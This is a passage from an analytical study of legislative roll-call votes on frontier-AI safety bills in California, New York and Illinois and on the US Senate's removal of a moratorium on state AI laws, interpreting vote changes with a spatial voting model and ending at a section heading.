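All ten Senate Republicans voted for the May text: Marie Alvarado-Gil, Steven Choi, Megan Dahle, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones, Roger Niello, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, Kelly Seyarto, Tony Strickland and Suzette Valladares. The three senators who did not vote, Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes, were Democrats.

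When the bill returned to the California Senate in September, the *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) recorded 29 votes for it and eight against. These totals do not show which senators changed their votes, but only three had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight noes came from senators who had voted yes then. Between eight and eleven of the bill's 37 supporters in May had stopped supporting it, and any Republican who voted no in September had voted yes in May. A Republican withdrawal of support would fit these totals well. If eight Republicans voted no and the other two did not vote, all 29 yes votes would have come from the 30 Democrats.

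In the spatial model, a stricter text should lose votes because it raises the cutpoint. Senators between the old and new cutpoints wanted a public computing cluster and some whistleblower protection, but not compulsory safety plans. They could vote yes in May and no in September without changing their views.

The May vote is poor evidence of support for restraint, because CalCompute would help people build AI and a senator who opposed all regulation of developers could still like it. The bill also had no registered opposition when its first Senate committee heard it in March. By September 9, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The text and the lobbying had both changed, and either change could have lost the bill votes.

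Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 casts some doubt on whether strictness drove the Senate's votes. SB 1047 won its final Senate vote 30–9, and SB 53 did no better, even though it had no audits, no bar on release and far lower penalties. Many of SB 53's opponents may have objected to any state regulation of frontier developers, in which case dropping the stricter duties would not have won them over.

### From 45–7 to 59–7 in the Assembly

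The Assembly took up SB 53 after 10 p.m. on September 12. That day, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported the vote as 45–7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available. The Assembly's Journal records it as 59–7. The noes match, and the Journal lists vote changes on several other bills that night but none on SB 53, so fourteen members most likely added a yes after the result was known, as members had done on SB 1047.

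The late votes on SB 1047 split seven to seven, but all fourteen late votes on SB 53 were in favour. SB 53 already had four votes more than it needed, so the late voters had little reason to vote except to put their support on record, and no one seems to have wanted to record late opposition.

Matching the names in the Journal to members' parties gives this breakdown:

| Assembly, September 12, 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
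|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 | 4 | 59 |
| No | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Not voting | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Senator Scott Wiener's office called the result a "bipartisan vote" in *What They Are Saying*. Four Republicans voted yes: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. But more Republicans avoided the vote than took either side.

Nearly all of the fourteen members who did not vote on SB 53 must have been present. Thirteen have a recorded vote on the bill immediately before it, and all fourteen took part in an 80–0 vote on another bill a few hours later. The fourteenth, Tina McKinnor, a Democrat who had voted for SB 53 in committee in July, may have been out of the room.

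The nine Republican abstentions suggest weak opposition rather than hidden support. Republicans were willing to vote no that night, since all 20 had opposed SB 63, a transportation bill that Wiener also wrote, shortly before. Only seven opposed SB 53, so the nine who abstained either objected to it less than to SB 63 or saw more risk in going on record against it.

Democrats could also have killed the bill by not voting, as they did the same night with SB 295, a business regulation bill. SB 295 failed 13–24 because 42 of the 60 Democrats did not vote. Only five abstained on SB 53.

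### Members who faced both bills

Of the 79 members who were in the Assembly for the SB 1047 vote, 55 were still there for SB 53. Among those who voted yes or no on both bills, at least four switched from no to yes, at least 28 voted the same way both times, and none switched from yes to no. Republicans cast all seven no votes on SB 53, and the only two Republicans who had voted for SB 1047 had left the Assembly by then.

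The four lawmakers who moved to yes were the Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia and the Republican Diane Dixon. At least 27 Democrats voted yes both times, and Josh Hoover, a Republican, voted no both times.

Other members moved partway toward support. Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat, and Joe Patterson, a Republican, went from voting no to not voting. The Democrats Liz Ortega and Stephanie Nguyen, who had no recorded vote on SB 1047, voted for SB 53. Sanchez had not supported SB 1047 either. In the other direction, at most four Democrats went from supporting SB 1047 to not voting on SB 53.

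### Milder text, company support or new members

Among members who voted, the newcomers were less favourable to SB 53 than the returning members, so new members do not explain the wider margin. The 25 who had joined since the SB 1047 vote backed the bill 19 to 5, with one not voting, while the returning members backed it 40 to 2, with 13 not voting.

Turnover helped remove the dissent among Democrats, but changed votes mattered as much. Seven Democrats had voted against SB 1047, and three of them (Evan Low, Kevin McCarty and Luz Rivas) had left by 2025. All 17 new Democrats voted for SB 53. Of the four opponents who remained, three switched to yes and the fourth did not vote.

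The milder text fits the Assembly's change in votes better. Milder text lowers a bill's cutpoint, which should gain it votes without losing any, as happened among the returning members.

Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Dixon all voted for SB 53 in the July committee, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025), when audit requirements were being added and the maximum penalty was still $10 million. They apparently did not need the September amendments to support the bill. Their reservations in 2024 were more likely about SB 1047's bar on release, shutdown requirement and broader liability for harm, which SB 53 never included. This evidence is not strong, because Irwin had also voted for SB 1047 in committee before opposing it on the floor.

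Companies had changed their positions too. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists only business and trade groups as opponents of SB 53. Individual developers could stay silent and leave the lobbying to those groups.

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. In a letter quoted in an Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, lawmakers who voted yes were asking these companies to change fairly little, although the bill would stop them from quietly abandoning those practices later.

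The remaining opponents mostly objected to details. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took the position "oppose unless amended" and thanked Wiener for the changes so far. They objected that the revenue threshold would exempt small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also wanted more flexible deadlines for incident reports and at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Democrats had further reasons to vote yes, since the California Democratic Party and the state's labour federation both supported the bill.

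The order of events helps a little in separating the effect of company support from the effect of the bill's text. Anthropic's letter describes provisions added on September 5, so it cannot have caused the yes votes in July. It may have influenced the floor votes a week after the amendments. But Anthropic gave the milder text as a reason for its support, so its endorsement was partly a result of the amendments and not an independent influence on those votes.

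The governor's position had shifted as well. Members voted on SB 1047 in 2024 while prominent Democrats were asking Newsom to veto it, whereas Wiener presented the 2025 bill as carrying out the recommendations of Newsom's experts. A Democrat who cared little about frontier AI could oppose the first bill and support the second out of loyalty to the governor, or to avoid a fight with large companies.

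LegiScan's list of roll calls on SB 53 includes no floor vote on restoring the audits. Such a vote would have helped separate these explanations, because the same members would have chosen between a milder and a stricter text on the same day, with the same governor and much the same lobbying.

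## New York's RAISE Act: the June 2025 votes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from an industry-backed group. The Senate passed it 58–1 and the Assembly by a reported 119–22. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a rewrite.

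The text that members voted on was stricter than SB 53, because it barred companies from deploying dangerous models, yet it passed by wider margins. At face value, the votes suggest that New York's legislators were more willing to restrain AI than California's, but part of the difference comes from how New York's Senate counts votes.

### What the legislature passed

The bill covered "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and its final training run cost over $100 million. A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, also counted if it cost more than $5 million. The bill exempted universities doing academic research.

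The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a model. They had to publish the protocol with redactions and show state officials a nearly complete copy on request. They also had to keep records of their safety tests and report any safety incident within 72 hours. These duties are on the first step of the scale of restraint, publishing and reporting.

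The bill reached the fourth step, a conditional ban on release, because of one sentence that barred large developers from deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. As under SB 1047, the developer judged the risk first, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court.

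The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, depending on severity. The attorney general could seek them without showing actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 1047 would have required one or the other. But the RAISE Act let the state recover only penalties, not damages, and gave injured people no new right to sue, so it largely skipped the third step, liability.

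### The cuts of June 9

The sponsors published the final text on June 9, leaving about as little time before the vote as the rules allowed. New York's constitution normally requires a bill to be on members' desks in final form for three days before a vote. The New York State Senate also published the June 3 version, and comparing the two shows what the sponsors removed.

| Provision | June 3 text | June 9 text, passed June 12 |
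|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees who report dangers | None |
| Before training | New entrants needed a safety protocol first | None |
| Harm done by a person using the model | Counted if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counted only if the developer's role was substantial and the harm foreseeable and preventable |
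| Evading liability | Courts could void waivers and look behind corporate structures | None |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | The same, according to severity |

The bill therefore lost the second step of the scale, outside audits, and kept the fourth, the ban. The ban became harder to enforce because, without auditors, the attorney general would have to judge whether a release was too risky from the developer's own protocol, test records and incident reports. The June 9 text did help somewhat by requiring developers to send protocols and incident reports directly to the attorney general as well as to the state's emergency services division.

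In an interview for Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), Bores discussed how the amendments had cut back the bill. Technology companies were lobbying hard in the same period, according to City & State's *Heading home, here's what lawmakers got done in the last legislative week* (2025). The timing suggests that the lobbying led to some of the cuts, though it doesn't show which company asked for which.

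Four days after the vote, *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* (Crouse, 2025) still listed third-party audits among the bill's requirements, though they had been removed. Some legislators may have made the same mistake and voted for what they thought was a stricter bill.

### How the Senate reached 58–1

The official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), confirms the tally and names the one opponent, Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester. It also shows that the Senate did not debate the bill. The Secretary called the roll, Gounardes explained his vote, and the Senate moved on to a property tax bill.

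On a routine roll call like this one, the New York Senate counts every senator present as a yes unless the senator signals a no, and the Secretary reads out only the opponents' names. In a vote on a town law bill a few minutes earlier, the Secretary first announced 44–15, then corrected the count to 43–16 and finally to 41–18, because each newly identified opponent had already been counted as a yes.

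This is nearly the reverse of California's practice, where a missing vote had the same effect as a no. Under New York's Senate rule, California Assembly members who were present but did not vote on SB 1047 would have added to its 48 yes votes. The 58 yes votes in New York therefore show that 58 senators did not object, though how many actively wanted the bill is unclear.

The senators' silence is still some evidence of their views, because objecting was easy. Of the 19 other bills in the same run of the calendar, 13 drew no more than two no votes, but five drew at least 12, all without a debate. Most of those five were tax bills, which senators evidently watched for. A senator could vote against the RAISE Act just by signaling, and only Cooney did. He gave no reason on the floor, although he rose four bills later to explain his vote on school construction in Rochester.

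Senators who wanted a debate could have asked to lay the bill aside, which sends it to a separate part of the session for questions and speeches. Anthony Palumbo, a Republican, did this with two prison bills that day. He and another Republican, George Borrello, cosponsored the RAISE Act. Their cosponsorship is better evidence of support than the roll call, because a senator has to choose to cosponsor a bill.

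### The vote by party

The transcript does not list the senators who voted for the RAISE Act, but their party breakdown can be inferred from another vote that day. The Senate passed a bill to end free gas hookups 34–25, with 21 Republicans and four Democrats opposed. Both votes had 59 participants, and the New York State Senate (2025) recorded four senators as excused on other bills that day. If the same senators voted on both bills, 37 Democrats and 21 of the chamber's 22 Republicans voted for the RAISE Act, Cooney voted against it, and three Democrats and one Republican were excused.

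Senate Republicans acted as a bloc in the gas vote on the same day, but they did not treat frontier AI as a party issue.

The Assembly took up the bill after the Senate, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). The chamber had 103 Democrats and 47 Republicans. The 22 noes and nine missing votes could account for at most 31 Republicans, so at least 16 Republicans voted yes and fewer than half voted no. The bill also had Republican cosponsors in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) lists Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis, though they had signed on before the June amendments.

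Both chambers voted on identical text, so there was no later concurrence vote in which members might have reconsidered.

### Catastrophic risk on the floor

Gounardes focused his short speech on catastrophic risk. He told senators that he was talking about the most expensive systems under development, not everyday chatbots, and that even the makers of those systems did not fully understand them. He warned of chemical and biological weapons, which he said the technology was already "fully capable" of creating.

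That went further than his own press release. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The release opened with a comparison to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt.

Gounardes described a bill that required safety plans in his speech, and his release listed published protocols, incident reports and penalties. Neither mentioned the ban on risky deployment. Bores spoke of "basic guardrails for AI safety" in a statement reported in MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025). A senator who relied on these descriptions would have placed the bill on the first step of the scale, much like SB 53, so that senator's yes vote would show support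 only for a milder bill than the one that passed.

No senator responded to Gounardes or questioned him about the RAISE Act. Later in the session, Republican Mark Walczyk questioned him at length about another of his AI bills, which required hidden labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. Walczyk asked whether the rules would drive AI businesses away from New York and whether they covered Snapchat filters and livestreams. Senators may have found video labels easier to ask about than the RAISE Act's provisions on weapons of mass destruction.

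### Companies and safety advocates

Gounardes cited a newspaper article by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as evidence that the industry wanted regulation. But Amodei had called for a national transparency standard, and Anthropic did not support the RAISE Act. The day after the vote, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought key definitions were too broad, 72 hours was too short for incident reports, and developers might get no chance to fix a problem before enforcement began. He also said multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. He thought state bills should stick to transparency.

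Bores called parts of this criticism misleading. He replied that the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on computing power, that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He argued that a guaranteed chance to fix violations would make enforcement ineffective.

The bill's text partly supports both sides. Clark was right that it contained no period for fixing violations and that a paperwork failure could in principle bring a fine. But the bill tied the size of the fine to the severity of the violation, and a company that has spent $100 million on training is small only compared with others in this industry. The bill defined safety incidents broadly, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, but an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased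 risk.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, objected to the whole idea. Anjney Midha, a general partner there, called the bill stupid and said it would only hurt the United States while rival countries raced ahead. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as they had SB 1047. Some safety advocates were angrier with Anthropic than with the bill's open opponents. One accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill and urged its employees to stop working on making its models more capable.

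Clark's preference for transparency rules helps explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September but not the RAISE Act. New York's legislators, unlike California's, did not have the backing of the developer most sympathetic to regulation when they voted for a deployment ban.

### A vote in the last week of session

The legislature passed 856 bills in its 2025 session, according to Cozen's *New York Note* (2025). City & State counted 563 that won final approval in roughly the last week, about two thirds of the total. The Senate alone passed 810 bills in that time. Few senators could have read many of them closely, and most had to rely on sponsors, staff and party leaders.

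The Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, which was responsible for the bill, never voted on it. Senate leaders moved the bill to the Rules Committee on June 12 and brought it to the floor the same day. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee had approved an earlier version in May, so at least some Assembly members had considered the subject before the June votes.

In this rush, a yes vote may show trust in colleagues more than a judgment about AI. But floor time was scarce, and leaders chose to use some of it on this bill despite the lobbying. The New York AI Act, a bill on transparency and discrimination in AI systems, passed the Senate that week but died in the Assembly. The RAISE Act's passage is therefore stronger evidence about the legislative leaders, who had to pick it, than about the other members who voted for it.

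Members who wanted the audits back, or the ban removed, could have voted no and tried again, because bills that failed in June remained live for the session beginning in January 2026. But waiting was risky, because Republicans in Congress were trying to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported that more than 50 New York legislators had signed a letter opposing that plan. For them, a yes vote also defended the state's right to regulate, whatever they thought of the bill's details.

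### Voting yes with a rewrite in prospect

Members also knew that the governor could reshape the bill. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it by passing a second one, called a chapter amendment. Cozen listed this among Hochul's options in June and noted that the legislature was unlikely to override a veto because Senate Democrats lacked a two-thirds majority. Crouse also reported that the governor might ask for revisions.

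In the spatial model, expecting the governor to soften the bill could win it votes. Suppose current law is at 0 and the bill is at 4, so the cutpoint is 2. If members are certain that the governor will soften the bill to 2, they are choosing between 0 and 2, and the cutpoint falls to 1. If they think there is an even chance of a rewrite, it falls only to about 1.7, because the stricter text might still become law. A possible veto leaves the cutpoint at 2, because a vetoed bill and a defeated one both leave current law in place.

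So members had good reason to expect a milder law and could vote yes on that basis, but it is hard to say whether many did. No senator mentioned a rewrite when the bill came up, and Gounardes presented it as a first step toward further regulation. The expectation would have mattered most to members who had read the bill closely enough to object to it, and the lack of questions suggests that few senators had. In the Assembly, 22 members voted no even though the governor might have softened the bill.

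## Illinois's SB 315: the 2026 votes on mandatory outside audits

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law requires outside audits, the second step on the scale of restraint. California's legislators had dropped audits from SB 53, and New York's sponsors had cut them from the RAISE Act three days before the vote. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to undergo audits under the Illinois law, supported the bill.

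### Duties and penalties

Much of the law follows California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and the transparency reports on new models. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a safety plan of the kind California requires. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

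The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

From January 2027, SB 315 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This is closer to registering a business than to prior government approval, the fifth step on the scale. The statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the law gives the state no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

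### What an auditor checks

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety plans and public reports. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from those rules and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

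The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether it is safe to release. As in California, each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum level of caution. Suppose one developer promises to test every six months whether its models can help with biological weapons but does so only once a year, while another promises yearly tests and does them. Only the first has departed from its framework, though both ran the same number of tests.

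Developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents, but can insist that the auditor read it on company premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

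Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A bad finding does not oblige the developer to stop training, withdraw a model or fix the problem by a set date. But the attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties if it breaks its own framework, and the audit could supply evidence that state officials would struggle to gather themselves. A developer could also respond to a bad finding by weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

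### Ten days of amendments

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). An 11–0 committee vote that March, listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), therefore had nothing to do with frontier AI. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the bill's whole text. She filed three more over the next ten days, the last on the day the Senate voted.

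At a hearing on May 13, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the text would stop a "next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The final version requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The amendments also specified what an audit report must contain, let developers protect trade secrets during an audit, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. They added the disclosure statements and fees, and clarified that the law gives private individuals no new right to sue.

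Schweikert attributes the amendments to requests and recommendations from the emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but she does not match each change to a source. The auditor qualifications address Curran's complaint, so Republicans probably wanted those. Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting proprietary information. The delay and the clause on private lawsuits could have come from any of the four.

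Despite that clause, someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the law preserves remedies under existing law. SB 315 neither created new liability nor removed existing liability, unlike two other bills. OpenAI had backed one of them, SB 3444, earlier in the spring. According to Fortune (2026), it would have protected developers from liability for a catastrophe unless they caused it "intentionally or recklessly". A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

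### Why developers and trade groups disagreed

As it had with SB 53, Anthropic said the bill built on practices that leading developers "already follow voluntarily", according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). A company that already pays for safety reports gains if its competitors have to do the same. OpenAI told legislators that the bill focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms, and left smaller companies free to innovate. It also saw the bill as a step toward a national standard.

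TechNet, which had also opposed SB 53, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the Senate committee that Illinois would be asking private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards or certifications. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also called the requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. The Chamber of Progress lists Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz among its partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Those partners may not all have opposed the bill, but the industry as a whole did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting it.

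TechNet had a point, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety has few such standards, and no state body certifies the auditors. On the other hand, checking a company against its own written plan takes less judgment than deciding whether its model is safe. The delay also gives auditors roughly a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

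Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, argued that audits would force startups to spend scarce capital on lawyers. The revenue threshold largely removes this concern, since companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million would not seem like much as the industry grew. He also warned that small companies adapting someone else's large model could fall under the definition of a frontier developer. This is possible because the bill counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as in later changes. However, such a company would face only the lighter duties on reports and incidents.

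### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the company's state strategy "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, he wanted several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice, according to a May 2026 Politico interview reposted by the advocacy group Encode. California and New York had already acted, and Illinois was next.

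A frontier developer offers much the same model in every state, so writing a separate safety plan for each one would make little sense. If the large states have matching rules, a developer can satisfy all of them with one plan and one set of reports, and people in states without a law benefit too. Congress can later use the shared rules as a template. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published after Pritzker signed the bill, describes the states as aligning while the federal government builds toward a national standard.

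Under SB 315, if the emergency management agency finds that a federal law, regulation or guidance document has equivalent requirements, including audits, a developer can choose to comply with the federal version instead.

Kudon used the same idea against the bill, saying the plan had been for three states to follow one framework and that Illinois was departing from it by adding audits. OpenAI saw no conflict. Its opinion piece in the Daily Herald praised the audits as a "more rigorous accountability requirement" and called the law "reverse federalism in action". Both descriptions can be accurate. If a developer runs one safety programme nationwide, the strictest state effectively sets its rules, and each new state can add requirements. But only Illinois can enforce the audit duty, and Congress could still override it.

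Matching laws may also make stricter ones harder to pass. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that modest standards might lead to stronger ones or might become "the long-term norm". A developer that wants predictable rules has good reason to support a mild standard before any state passes a strict one.

### The roll calls

The Senate Executive Committee backed Edly-Allen's first amendment 13–0 on May 13 and the second by the same margin on May 20. All four Republicans on the committee (Curran, Neil Anderson, Sue Rezin and Jil Tracy) voted for the second amendment, according to the roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026).

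The full Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill the next day, with two members not voting. The chamber had 40 Democrats, so the yes votes included at least 12 of its 19 Republicans. LegiScan lists only the totals, but the five opponents were probably Republicans, because Democrats controlled the chamber and sponsored the bill. They may have opposed it because they shared TechNet's doubts about the audits or preferred to leave AI to the federal government.

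The House passed the Senate's text unchanged, so the bill needed no concurrence vote. Eight of the 118 seats had no recorded vote. With 78 Democrats in the chamber, at least 32 of the 40 Republicans must have voted yes. Two days earlier, the House had voted 66–29 to speed up the bill by waiving its notice rule for committee hearings. At least 21 of the 29 members who opposed the waiver then voted for the bill, so most of them evidently objected more to the haste, or to the majority's control of the calendar, than to the audits.

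Leaders of both parties also clearly signaled their support to members. The Democratic Speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, and the Republican leader, Tony McCombie, both became chief cosponsors on the day of the vote. In the Senate, Rezin was the only Republican to cosponsor the bill before it passed. Seven more, including Curran, signed on between May 27 and May 30, too late to affect the Senate's vote. Like the late votes in California's Assembly, these late cosponsorships suggest that Republicans wanted to be associated with the bill.

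### Readier legislators or a cheaper vote

These margins may mean that legislators had become more willing to restrain developers. They had more reason for concern than in 2025. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had warned states to stand down. At least 44 Republicans across the two chambers still voted yes. The audit requirement also stayed in the bill despite opposition from several trade groups.

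The other reading is that the developers' consent had made it politically easy to vote yes. In the spatial model, a bill at 2 with current law at 0 has a cutpoint of 1. If opposition from leading developers adds a penalty of 4 for voting yes, the cutpoint rises to 2. When the developers drop their opposition, it falls back to 1, and members between 1 and 2 switch to yes without wanting any more restraint than before. The law firm Akerman similarly describes SB 315 as a narrow bill designed to avoid political and constitutional "landmines".

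Other Senate votes that spring, as reported by Governing, help to show how unusual the 52–5 margin was.

| Subject of the bill | Illinois Senate vote |
|---|---|
| Detecting suicide risk among AI users | 57–0 |
| Bots that buy event tickets | 57–0 |
| Telling callers they are talking to a machine | 56–1 |
| Sale of sensitive personal data | 54–3 |
| Frontier AI audits and reporting (SB 315) | 52–5 |
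| Software that coordinates rents | 34–21 |

Near-unanimous votes were common on technology bills, and SB 315 drew more opposition than most of them. Its lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence of special concern about frontier AI. Senators did divide over the rent bill, which would stop landlords from coordinating prices through shared software, and at least two Democrats must have opposed it.

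Illinois had no earlier vote on frontier AI, so the votes also cannot show whether the same legislators changed their views. Legislators kept the audits, which TechNet and its allies wanted removed, and this is better evidence of readiness than the margin. But they did not have to overrule OpenAI or Anthropic to do so. The developers' consent better explains the size of the majorities, particularly the 110–0 vote, though some members would presumably have supported audits over the developers' objections. The roll calls cannot show how many, because the bill combined the audits with milder reporting duties, and LegiScan lists no separate floor vote on the audits.

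## The US Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws

Early on July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium was meant to stop states from enforcing those laws for ten years. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and California's SB 53 was still a bill about public computing and whistleblowers.

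A yes vote only kept Congress from interfering with states that might regulate AI. Senators were also far more divided over the moratorium than the 99–1 tally suggests, because its supporters voted against it once they knew it had lost.

### What the moratorium would have blocked

Section 43201 of the House bill directly barred states and localities from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). The ban covered any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems include ordinary programs, such as those that rank job applicants, so the ban reached far beyond frontier models.

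The bill would still have let states enforce laws that promoted the use of AI, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal news site. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the House also exempted laws with criminal penalties before passing the bill. That exemption would not have covered the RAISE Act or SB 53, which rely on civil penalties.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. The bill would add $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections, and let states spend it on AI infrastructure too. A state that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. In late June, Cruz relabelled the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium,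 Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

The strength of this condition depended on how much money a state could lose. The last version of the text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk contracts. Splitting the rest equally among the 50 states would give each $9.5 million, which a state as large as California could easily refuse. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the bill also put the programme's existing $42.45 billion at risk, or about $850 million per state. Cruz denied this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

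The text partly supports each of them. It let federal officials take back grants from a state that accepted any of the new $500 million and then enforced its AI laws, and it did not clearly limit this to the new money. But the clause did not apply to a state that took none of the $500 million.

### Why it was in a budget bill

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority. Democrats in Congress were united against the moratorium, so reconciliation was its most realistic route into law. It also put the moratorium in the same bill as tax cuts that few Republicans were willing to vote down.

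The Byrd rule keeps policy changes unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. In a floor speech on June 3, printed in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey threatened to use the rule against the House's ban on state AI laws, arguing that the ban had no effect on the federal budget. The Record lists the speaker as Jeff Merkley, apparently in error, since the speaker claims authorship of Markey's AI Civil Rights Act. Cruz's version was easier to defend because it changed who could receive federal money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided on June 21 that it complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive.

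Democrats on the Commerce Committee asked on June 11 for a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The committee did not hold one, so senators had no recorded vote on the moratorium before July 1. Their earlier positions have to be inferred from public statements and the House's votes.

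### The House votes in May

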